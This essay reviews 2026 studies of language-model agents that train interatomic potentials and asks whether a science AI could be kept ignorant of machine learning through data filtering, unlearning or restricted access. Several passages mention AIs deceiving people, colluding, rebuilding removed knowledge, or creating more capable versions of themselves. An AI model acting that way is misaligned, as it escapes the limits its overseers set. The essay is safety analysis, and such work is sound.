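In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) asked their agent for a potential that could describe polarization switching in a single layer of copper indium thiophosphate. Each copper atom sits above or below the middle of the layer, and an electric field can reverse the material's polarization by pushing the copper atoms across.

To save computing time, the agent had to distil an existing teacher potential instead of using DFT. It had to train several student potentials, run simulations with them, have the teacher label the atomic arrangements on which they disagreed, and retrain. The task description fixed the network settings and required the agent to stop after five rounds, or once the force error on held-out data fell below 0.10 eV/Å. The agent chose the simulation temperatures and lengths.

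The first attempt took 21 steps and 44 minutes. The agent recovered from two software errors by itself and reached a force error of 0.082 eV/Å. This met the target before active learning began, so the loop never ran. But the simulations lasted only 1 picosecond, and a copper atom needs about 10 picoseconds or more to cross. No atom crossed, so the potential had learned only how copper vibrates in place.

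Zhang and Yakobson then required the agent to read the paper that introduced the teacher and take notes on its training method. They also required each initial simulation to last at least 20 picoseconds.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 21 | 45 |
| Initial simulations | Five, at 200–500 K, 1 ps each | Four, at 100–800 K, 20 ps each |
| Copper atoms past the middle of the layer | None | 38% of recorded positions at 500 K, 45% at 800 K |
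| Rounds of active learning | 0 | 2 |
| Force error (eV/Å) | 0.082 | 0.103 at first, 0.098 at the end |

The second potential has the higher error because its test included the crossings. Active learning added little, as the first round left the error at 0.103 and the second brought it just under the target. Zhang and Yakobson used the teacher rather than the student for their later simulations of the material, so the force error is the main evidence that the student works.

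### Was the missing knowledge physics or machine learning?

Zhang and Yakobson conclude that the agent wrote code reliably but lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. Here it mostly lacked knowledge of physics, such as how long a copper atom takes to cross, which depends on the material. One sentence about simulation length was enough to get crossings into the data.

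In the paper, the agent was also taught DP-GEN's rule of labelling only the arrangements with moderate disagreement among the students. This rule is closer to machine learning, and the agent used it well. At 1,000 K, where the disagreement reached 87.5 eV/Å, it kept only 26 of 501 arrangements. But the first attempt ended before the agent had to select anything, so ignorance of the rule can't have caused that failure. The rule had also been published, so it is an odd example of tacit knowledge.

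The same agent failed in a similar way on a task that involved no training. Zhang and Yakobson asked it for the temperature at which the material loses its polarization, using the unmodified teacher potential. The agent answered 230 ± 35 K, based on simulations that had not converged. Its data showed more polarization at 350 K than at 300 K, which is physically implausible. After they added a sentence telling it to check for convergence first, it found 261 ± 10 K in half as many steps.

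An agent from Los Alamos National Laboratory had the same kind of gap. In *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026), the agent picked a ready-made potential from a public repository or used one the researchers supplied, so it never trained anything. It calculated the melting point of aluminium as 868 K, while a conventional program using the same potential gave 934 ± 20 K. When the prompt explained how to simulate solid and liquid side by side, the agent got about 948 K.

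Part of MatClaw's failure did concern machine learning. The agent tested its potential on another short simulation like the ones it had trained on, and accepted the low error. Checking that test data resemble the intended use is a basic precaution, and the language model's training data almost certainly covered it. Applying it here still requires enough physics to know that the atoms should be crossing.

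When an agent gets this wrong, nothing crashes. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, use the term "silent error" for a result that looks plausible but is physically wrong. They had agents use a pretrained potential to simulate lithium moving through a battery electrolyte 30 times. A team of agents that checked one another's work made four silent errors, while a single agent with the same instructions made 12. Both setups ran on GPT-5 models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

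### Training in stages

In *Lang2MLIP*, Li, Orimo and Charoenphakdee (2026) began with the prompt "SEI of lithium battery". The solid electrolyte interphase (SEI) is a thin layer that forms between a battery's electrode and its liquid electrolyte. From bottom to top, their model has graphite, lithium carbonate, an organic lithium compound and the electrolyte.

The user contributed much more than the four-word prompt. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, asked several rounds of questions, and the user's answers specified the layers, the solvents and their ratio, the salt concentration, the exposed face of the graphite and the temperature. Apart from the choice of reference method, the answers all concerned chemistry. The agents then built 60 starting structures, covering single materials, pairs in contact and the full stack, and set ten aside for validation.

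From then on, nobody intervened. A decision-making agent read the log after each step and picked the next action from a list of seven:

| Action | What it does | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reference calculation | Simulates the validation structures with the reference method | 1 |
| Sample | Runs simulations to produce new arrangements | 6 |
| Select data | Picks arrangements with large errors and labels them | 5 |
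| Train | Trains the potential or continues its training | 6 |
| Evaluate | Compares the potential's simulations with the reference | 2 |
| Prune | Removes bad data or unstable potentials | 0 |
| End | Returns the potential and a report | 1 |

Training moved from single materials to pairs and then to the full stack. Simulations of graphite touching lithium carbonate collapsed in 14 of 30 runs at step 7. The agent responded by taking 17.5% of the arrangements from that interface for training, compared with 7.5% from an interface that had stayed stable. After retraining, all 62 simulations in the next batch ran to the end. The agent stopped after six trainings, with 7,526 structures in the dataset.

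Li and colleagues describe this curriculum as emergent, but the agent's prompt included instructions to start with simple materials and move on to interfaces later, along with an example. The prompt also effectively fixed the first three actions, and included suggestions to select about 30% of arrangements when the potential was unstable and 5–10% when it was stable. The agent worked out for itself which interface was failing and how to divide the effort.

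To find out which parts of the system mattered, Li and colleagues trained two simpler versions. One started from five structures a person had picked, all single materials with no interfaces. The other used the agents' starting structures but trained only once.

| | Hand-picked structures, trained once | Agents' structures, trained once | Full system | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training structures | 3,200 | 3,312 | 7,526 | – |
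| Density (g/cm³) | Fell to nearly zero | 1.500 | 1.477 | 1.485 |
| Lithium diffusion (10⁻⁷ cm²/s) | – | −4.6 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Oxygen diffusion (10⁻⁷ cm²/s) | – | 4.2 | 25.8 | 22.9 |
| Phosphorus diffusion (10⁻⁷ cm²/s) | – | 85.5 | 103 | 159 |

The two simpler versions had almost the same amount of data, so the starting structures probably explain why one collapsed and the other didn't. Knowing that a layered system needs interfaces in its training data mostly takes knowledge of chemistry, and a chemist with some simulation experience would likely have included them. The loop then fixed most of the diffusion rates, including a physically meaningless negative one, though phosphorus still moved a third too slowly. Li and colleagues did not train a single-pass version on 7,526 structures, so some of this improvement may simply come from having more than twice as much data.

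The reference is another learned potential, PFP, rather than DFT. PFP is a pretrained potential from Preferred Networks, where Li and colleagues work. The table therefore shows how well a small potential copied a large one, and the copy would reproduce any errors PFP makes about the interfaces.

Using PFP also made the loop easier to run, because PFP is fast enough that the program could apparently measure the error on new arrangements and select those with the largest errors. With DFT, it would have had to estimate those errors in advance. MatClaw's teacher also labeled data for its agent with similarly little compute.

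An agent can also work with real DFT data. In *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent sample 200 structures of a lithium conductor, submit the DFT jobs, compare four pretrained potentials on the results and fine-tune a small version of MACE. The agent followed written procedures, called skills, that human experts had prepared for each stage. The error on validation data fell during fine-tuning, but the paper does not report any material properties predicted with the new potential.

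### Editing the training code

MatClaw and Lang2MLIP gave their agents little control over the network. *MLIPilot* (Osaro, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the data and let the agent rewrite the code that trains a MACE potential. Each agent had up to ten experiments. Before each one, it had to write down what it expected to improve and what might get worse. The program then trained and scored the potential. If the score improved, the program kept the change; otherwise, it restored the previous best version. The agent could not edit the scoring code, and the program checked that this code was intact before every run.

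The score is a weighted average of how far each measurement is from its target:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad p_i=\min\!\left(\frac{x_i}{t_i},\,c_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the measured value, $t_i$ the target, $w_i$ the weight and $c_i$ a cap that stops one bad measurement from dominating the score. For speed, where higher is better, the fraction is inverted. A score of 1 means the potential meets its targets on average, and a lower score is better. The program also rejects any potential whose error or energy drift is more than four times its target, whatever its overall score. Energy drift is a change in total energy during a simulation that should conserve it, and a large drift means the simulation can't be trusted.

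GPT-5.5's last two experiments on a set of small organic molecules show how the rule works:

| | Target | Weight | Ninth experiment | Tenth experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV/atom) | 10 | 3 | 9.52 | 8.70 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 10 | 3 | 9.83 | 9.47 |
| Energy drift (meV/atom/ps) | 1 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.418 |
| Speed (steps/s) | 50 | 0.3 | 70 | 70 |
| Score | | | 0.831 | 0.833 |

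The program rejected the tenth potential because of weights that people had set in advance. The potential was more accurate on both energies and forces, and its drift was well within the target, so a chemist might reasonably have preferred it.

Osaro and colleagues compared four language models on two datasets. One contained molecules with DFT energies and forces, and the other contained 200 distorted copper crystals with labels calculated from a simple approximate formula.

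| | Molecules: score | Molecules: energy error (meV/atom) | Copper: score | Copper: energy error (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 2.66 | 52.0 | 4.50 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 9.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.29 | 17.8 | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-24B | 1.06 | 14.3 | 1.19 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.82 | 28.7 | 1.30 | 2.37 |

Only GPT-5.5 met the energy targets of 10 meV/atom for the molecules and 1 meV/atom for copper. On the molecules, it first told the program to give energy errors more weight. It then tried longer training, which caused so much energy drift that the program rejected the result. A lower learning rate didn't help. GPT-5.5 then switched to a variant of MACE that rescales its output, reasoning that the molecules' energies vary widely. It also replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which keeps a few badly predicted molecules from dominating the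 fit. The force error then fell from 12.5 to 9.6 meV/Å.

The other models failed in more ordinary ways. Mistral-24B lost two experiments to coding errors before it recovered. GPT-4.1 crashed one job and produced a potential with severe energy drift in another. Qwen3-32B used twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 on the molecules but completed only three experiments before it stopped responding.

The gains look larger than they are because the default settings were poor. On copper, GPT-5.5's first change was to train for 500 passes through the data instead of 50, which alone cut the score from 4.50 to 0.75. Most people who have trained a neural network would have tried it. Osaro and colleagues didn't run a standard hyperparameter optimizer for comparison, so it's unclear how much the agent's reasoning added.

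Luck also affects the scores. GPT-5.5's final copper experiment apparently repeated its best settings with a different random seed, and the score worsened from 0.40 to 0.54. Earlier, the program had accepted a change that improved the score by only 0.005. Keeping the best of ten noisy results favours lucky runs, and the agents saw scores from the same test data throughout. Osaro and colleagues acknowledge that a fair estimate of accuracy would need a separate test set that the agents never see.

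The scorecard's stability test lasts 2.5 picoseconds, which is too short for a copper atom to cross the layer in Zhang and Yakobson's material, so the scorecard would not have revealed MatClaw's mistake. Someone who knew the material would have had to add a test for switching.

### How much machine learning each agent did

On the four levels of machine learning knowledge, the systems divide like this:

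| System | What the agent decided | What people had fixed | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomisticSkills | Which pretrained potential to fine-tune | Step-by-step procedures | Running a fit, with a little configuring |
| MatClaw | Simulation conditions and training data | Network settings, target error | Configuring a fit |
| Lang2MLIP | Order of most actions, where to add data, when to stop | Type of potential, training scripts, outline of the curriculum | Diagnosing, in a simple form |
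| MLIPilot | Loss, network variant and size, length of training | Data, tests, scorecard | Diagnosing |

Lang2MLIP's diagnosis required little knowledge of machine learning, because adding data from an interface is an obvious remedy when simulations of that interface collapse. GPT-5.5 needed more of that knowledge to connect the spread of molecular energies with how a network scales its output.

None of the agents designed a new learning method. GPT-5.5 switched to a different network variant, which Osaro and colleagues call a discovery, but the MACE software already offered both that variant and the Huber loss. The closest case is ILMlip, the fast pretrained potential from November 2026, where language models helped a lot but a person was still in charge of the design. Hänseroth and Dreßler report that Hänseroth conceived the study and wrote the potential's code with help from language models.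 Claude Opus 5.5 later helped test, debug and speed up the software and translate it into C++, while Hänseroth directed the work and checked the results.

### The same loop in AI research

Osaro and colleagues adapted MLIPilot's procedure from AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In AutoResearch, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs an experiment and keeps the change only if it improves the result. Over about 700 experiments, AutoResearch cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.8. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which agents with different specialities improved three training recipes without human involvement in the search.

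The main differences are in what the agent trains and how the program judges it:

| | MLIPilot | AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Model being trained | Interatomic potential | Small language model |
| Data | About 5,000 molecules, or 140 copper crystals | Text |
| Experiments | Up to 10 per campaign | About 700 |
| Objective | Several physical targets, with limits on error and drift | One measure of how well the model predicts text |

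Both of these are small compared with training a leading language model, where a single run can occupy a large data centre for weeks. Tuning a MACE potential in an afternoon does not show that an agent can manage a run of that size, which would allow few failed experiments.

Training interatomic potentials and AI research overlap much more in skills than in data. GPT-5.5 made nine changes after its first run on the molecules. Three were specific to potentials or to these molecules: two changed the weight on energy errors and one changed the output scaling. The other six changed the length of training, the learning rate, the depth of the network or the loss. An engineer might try any of these six on almost any neural network, so this kind of science is hard to separate from AI research.

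## Can a science AI be kept ignorant of machine learning and still run these loops?

A developer who wants an AI that can train potentials but can't help with AI research has to separate two overlapping bodies of knowledge. The best-known proposals for restricted science AIs offer little guidance on how to do so, because they withhold other things.

### What the proposals withhold

STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The training data would leave out information about people, because a model that knows little about how humans think would have more trouble deceiving them. Developers would use transparency tools, which show what a model is computing, to check that it never considers anything outside this sandbox. The proposal doesn't exclude machine learning, which is a branch of mathematics and engineering, so a STEM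 AI could presumably study it. The proposal does note the related danger that a model confined to its sandbox might build other models that are not. It also warns that a STEM AI's inventions could make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the case for withholding models of human preferences, approval and behaviour from an AI. If an AI that designs a city's transit system has learned what people approve of, a design that looks good to them is weaker evidence that the design is good. The paper doesn't mention machine learning knowledge, but some of its reasoning applies there too. It points out that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who set it. A dataset of atomic forces, with the software that fits it, likewise contains information about machine learning. The paper also argues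 that human modelling is best done very well or not at all. Partial knowledge of machine learning may be just as bad as partial human modelling, since an operator who can fit a model but can't recognize a bad fit will trust wrong results.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, designed to have no goals, almost no ability to act, and no memory from one question to the next. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories.

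Scientist AI would run a discovery loop, with people carrying out the experiments. It would favour experiments whose results should most reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. The standard measure of this is the expected information gain,

$$I(x)=H(y\mid x)-\sum_T p(T)\,H(y\mid x,T)$$

where $p(T)$ is the probability of theory $T$, and $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the result $y$ of experiment $x$. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one gives a reaction a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%, running the reaction should yield 0.53 bits. If they give 60% and 40%, it should yield only 0.03 bits, so the system would usually choose the first experiment.

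Bengio and colleagues would build all of this from neural networks, but a system made of neural networks doesn't have to know anything about them. But the researchers don't propose withholding that knowledge. One of the three uses they plan for Scientist AI is helping to design safer superintelligent systems, which would require knowing a great deal about machine learning. They also allow its theories to include a fitted machine learning model when nothing more compact explains the data.

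Bengio and colleagues come closest to withholding knowledge of machine learning when they discuss narrow AIs. A general system would generate training data for a single field, and a narrow AI trained on those data would lack expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking. They warn that a narrow AI might still find a way to create more capable versions of itself. Withholding knowledge of machine learning extends their idea because it is meant to reduce that risk.

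### The case that ignorance would work

During a standard campaign, the operator makes few decisions about the model. A service such as BO-MCP fits the surrogate, VASP can automatically set the threshold for calling DFT, and fixes such as LogEI come in software updates. With random checks, a chemist can tell that a potential is failing without knowing why.

People could then make the repairs. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. A language-model agent needed about an hour in total and ran experiments twice as fast. Having people make every decision would slow a laboratory down, but at the same rate they could handle one experiment in twenty in under two hours. Real repairs would probably take longer than 13 minutes each, though a campaign might need fewer of them.

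People may have to watch the loop anyway. In the same campaign, the language model kept to a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that people found only by inspecting its work. With the same budget, a team of experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model.

A second AI could make the repairs if people were too slow. It would need the settings, results and diagnostics as columns of numbers, but it often wouldn't need to know the chemistry. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed a bad fit in the dye laboratory without being told that the variables were dyes. However, this only moves the machine learning knowledge into another system, and Bengio and colleagues warn that AIs with complementary skills might collude. A small diagnostic program would be safer than a second general-purpose agent, if it could do the job.

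### The case that it would not

Some diagnoses require knowledge of both the material and the model, such as noticing that a Gaussian process has smoothed over a sudden change in a vanadium oxide film. If the science AI knows only the material and whoever makes the repairs knows only the model, both may miss the error.

A scientist also needs statistics. Chemists fit calibration lines, estimate errors and plan experiments whether or not they use machine learning. Without statistics, an AI couldn't tell whether a 0.8° difference between two contact angles was real or just measurement error.

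Basic statistics is also close to machine learning mathematically. To fit a straight line, a chemist chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimize

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i\left(y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\right)^2,\qquad f_\theta(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2x$$

If the chemist replaces the line $f_\theta$ with a neural network, there is usually no formula for the best parameters, but repeated small steps downhill will improve them:

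$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the basic rule for training a neural network, and an AI that knew calculus and least squares could plausibly work it out.

Language models can also pick up skills that their training text never covered. According to Willison (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (2026) reports testing models trained on such text on problems in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. With other Python functions in the prompt as examples and 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some of the problems.

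The published example is easy. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is far from inventing a training method, but a newer and larger model would presumably get further, and it would know much more recent mathematics.

### Two bodies of knowledge

The strongest reply to this objection is that an AI that rediscovers how to train a small network still wouldn't know how to improve a frontier language model. The two jobs differ enormously in scale. Inverting the kernel table for all 48 mixtures in a dye campaign takes about 100,000 arithmetic operations. Osaro and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's best molecular potential took 38 minutes to train on 5,015 molecules. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters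 on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training each model took about $2\times10^{22}$ operations. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues describe them as less capable than other open models of similar size.

Training a frontier model takes skills that a discovery loop almost never needs. Engineers have to spread one model over thousands of processors, keep the run going when some of them fail, and predict from small runs how a large one will behave. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn more reward from people or from an automatic scorer. In the campaigns so far, only AssayFormer, the small network for choosing CRISPR experiments, clearly needed reinforcement learning.

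| Knowledge | Use in discovery loops | Use in improving a frontier language model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, error estimates, experimental design | Constant | Helpful for analysing tests, but nowhere near enough |
| Gaussian processes and acquisition functions | Configuring and diagnosing Bayesian optimization | Small, mostly for tuning settings |
| Training and fine-tuning small neural networks | Interatomic potentials, X-ray analysis | Substantial, since many of the same choices arise |
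| Large-scale training and reinforcement learning for language models | Almost none | Central |

Most of the overlap is in the third row. People who build potentials and people who build language models both choose loss functions and learning rates, distil large models into small ones, and try to prevent catastrophic forgetting. A science AI would need this knowledge to train its own potentials, unless somebody else supplied a fixed training procedure, but it could optimize laboratory recipes without it.

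A loop can contribute to AI research even if its operator knows nothing about the subject. If an optimizer's settings are learning rates and its score is a language model's test error, the same program that mixed dyes will tune a training run. Chen and colleagues included this kind of tuning in their tests of optimizers. Developers would therefore have to restrict what the loop is connected to, as well as what its operator knows. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for narrow agents, such as one that can act only by operating a drug-discovery robot.

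### Is a loop that refits its surrogate improving itself?

In a weak sense, it is, because a better surrogate picks more useful experiments, and their results improve the surrogate further.

This feedback soon runs into limits. Suppose a laboratory repeats one measurement $n$ times. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the Gaussian process has a remaining variance at that setting of

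$$\sigma^2=\frac{0.1}{n+0.1}$$

The standard deviation is 0.30 after one measurement, 0.10 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so halving it soon takes about four times as many measurements. Choosing experiments well reduces the number needed, but that reduction doesn't keep growing as the surrogate improves. The surrogate is also limited by the quality of its training data, since a potential trained on DFT inherits DFT's errors. It can't learn about anything its inputs leave out, and each experiment still takes the robot several minutes.

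Bengio and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which AI innovation no longer needs people. To reach that point, an AI would have to get better at improving AI. Refitting a surrogate doesn't change the fitting method. When GPT-5.5 edited the training code for a copper potential, the potential improved but GPT-5.5's weights stayed the same, and a better model of copper doesn't help GPT-5.5 write better code.

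The Qwen model in the CRISPR study is a harder case because the model that improved was also the one choosing the experiments. Edwards and colleagues trained it partly on its own simulated campaigns, and it became better at choosing. But people designed the training, and the gain was in finding genes. The clearest warning sign would be an agent that improves the training of language models and is then replaced by the resulting model. AutoResearch does the first part of this on a very small scale.

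### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Developers could try to keep a model ignorant by filtering its training text. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In one version, a trained classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.4% of those in the main training set.

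The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens about that biology, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a separation closer to the one a science AI would need, removing medicine while keeping biology. The program filtered individual tokens, so a biology article with a few medical sentences lost only the medical parts. After filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent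 was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

Filtering by token would probably suit machine learning better too, because many papers in chemistry and materials science now contain a paragraph on how the researchers trained a model. A model can learn a subject from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

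But machine learning may be harder to remove than medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. The details of training a frontier model fit that description fairly well, but regression and uncertainty appear throughout science. A blocklist with words like "model", "training" and "regression" would flag a large part of modern chemistry. Developers would do better to filter out the material in the bottom row of the table and keep the material in the top row. The third row is difficult because a filter that removed neural-network training would probably also remove much of the literature on interatomic potentials.

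Another approach is to concentrate the unwanted knowledge in a small part of the network during training and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this with biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. The model took 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover the deleted knowledge, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers can keep both versions and give the full one only to trusted users. A laboratory could then run campaigns with the reduced version and use the full one for difficult repairs. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the filtered-out text during training to make the subject harder to learn later.

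Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, looks less promising. Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that a model may rebuild a removed capability from its remaining knowledge. This is a particular concern for machine learning because it follows so directly from calculus and statistics.

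### Relearning from documents and code

Most of these tests measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. A science AI could get it back much more easily by reading. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. *UnUnlearning* (2024) similarly argues that a model that has never learned a concept can reason about it if a user describes it using concepts the model has learned.

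A laboratory computer holds many such descriptions. The formulas for a Gaussian process take up half a page, and a library like scikit-learn includes documentation and readable source code. The papers an AI needs for chemistry often explain the fitting too. MatClaw's agent had to read the paper behind its teacher potential before it could train a useful copy. Removing the libraries would not be enough if the model already knew the subject, since Sara wrote a Gaussian process in plain Python.

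O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, can stop the model from using dangerous biology even when the answer is in its prompt. It failed when they fine-tuned the model and also put passages containing the answer in the prompt. Used on machine learning topics in a science AI, it could also block too much, because the AI might no longer understand a warning from its own fitting service.

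It may be more practical to give the AI machine learning knowledge only when it needs it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. In a discovery loop, the service could supply a page about length-scales when a fit goes wrong and record that it did so. If the AI kept no memory between tasks, as Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, it would not retain what it learned for the next campaign. Óptima's specialist agent, by contrast, saves notes on what it has learned and reuses them later. Deleting such notes would be easy, but the agent would then have to relearn the same things each time.

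### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have removed machine learning knowledge from a model and then measured how well the model did science. The closest is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI from 500 billion tokens of training text. The filtered models behaved badly less often than the unfiltered ones. But the study did not measure scientific ability, and only some text about AI systems is about how to train them.

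A direct test would compare two models that differ only in this filtering. Both would run the same campaigns with the same fitting service. The researchers would plant faults, such as a false reading of 180°, a length-scale that is far too long, and a committee of networks that agree on the wrong force. A third model, with the same amount of unrelated text removed, would show whether any loss in performance came from the missing subject or from less data. The test would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to run a campaign. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models big enough to show dangerous capabilities.

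The filtered model would probably handle the false reading as well as the other two, since finding it mostly takes common sense about instruments. It would be more likely to miss the bad length-scale, at least until somebody gave it a page of documentation. The committee's shared error is harder to predict, because agents with full knowledge of machine learning have also accepted incorrect potentials.
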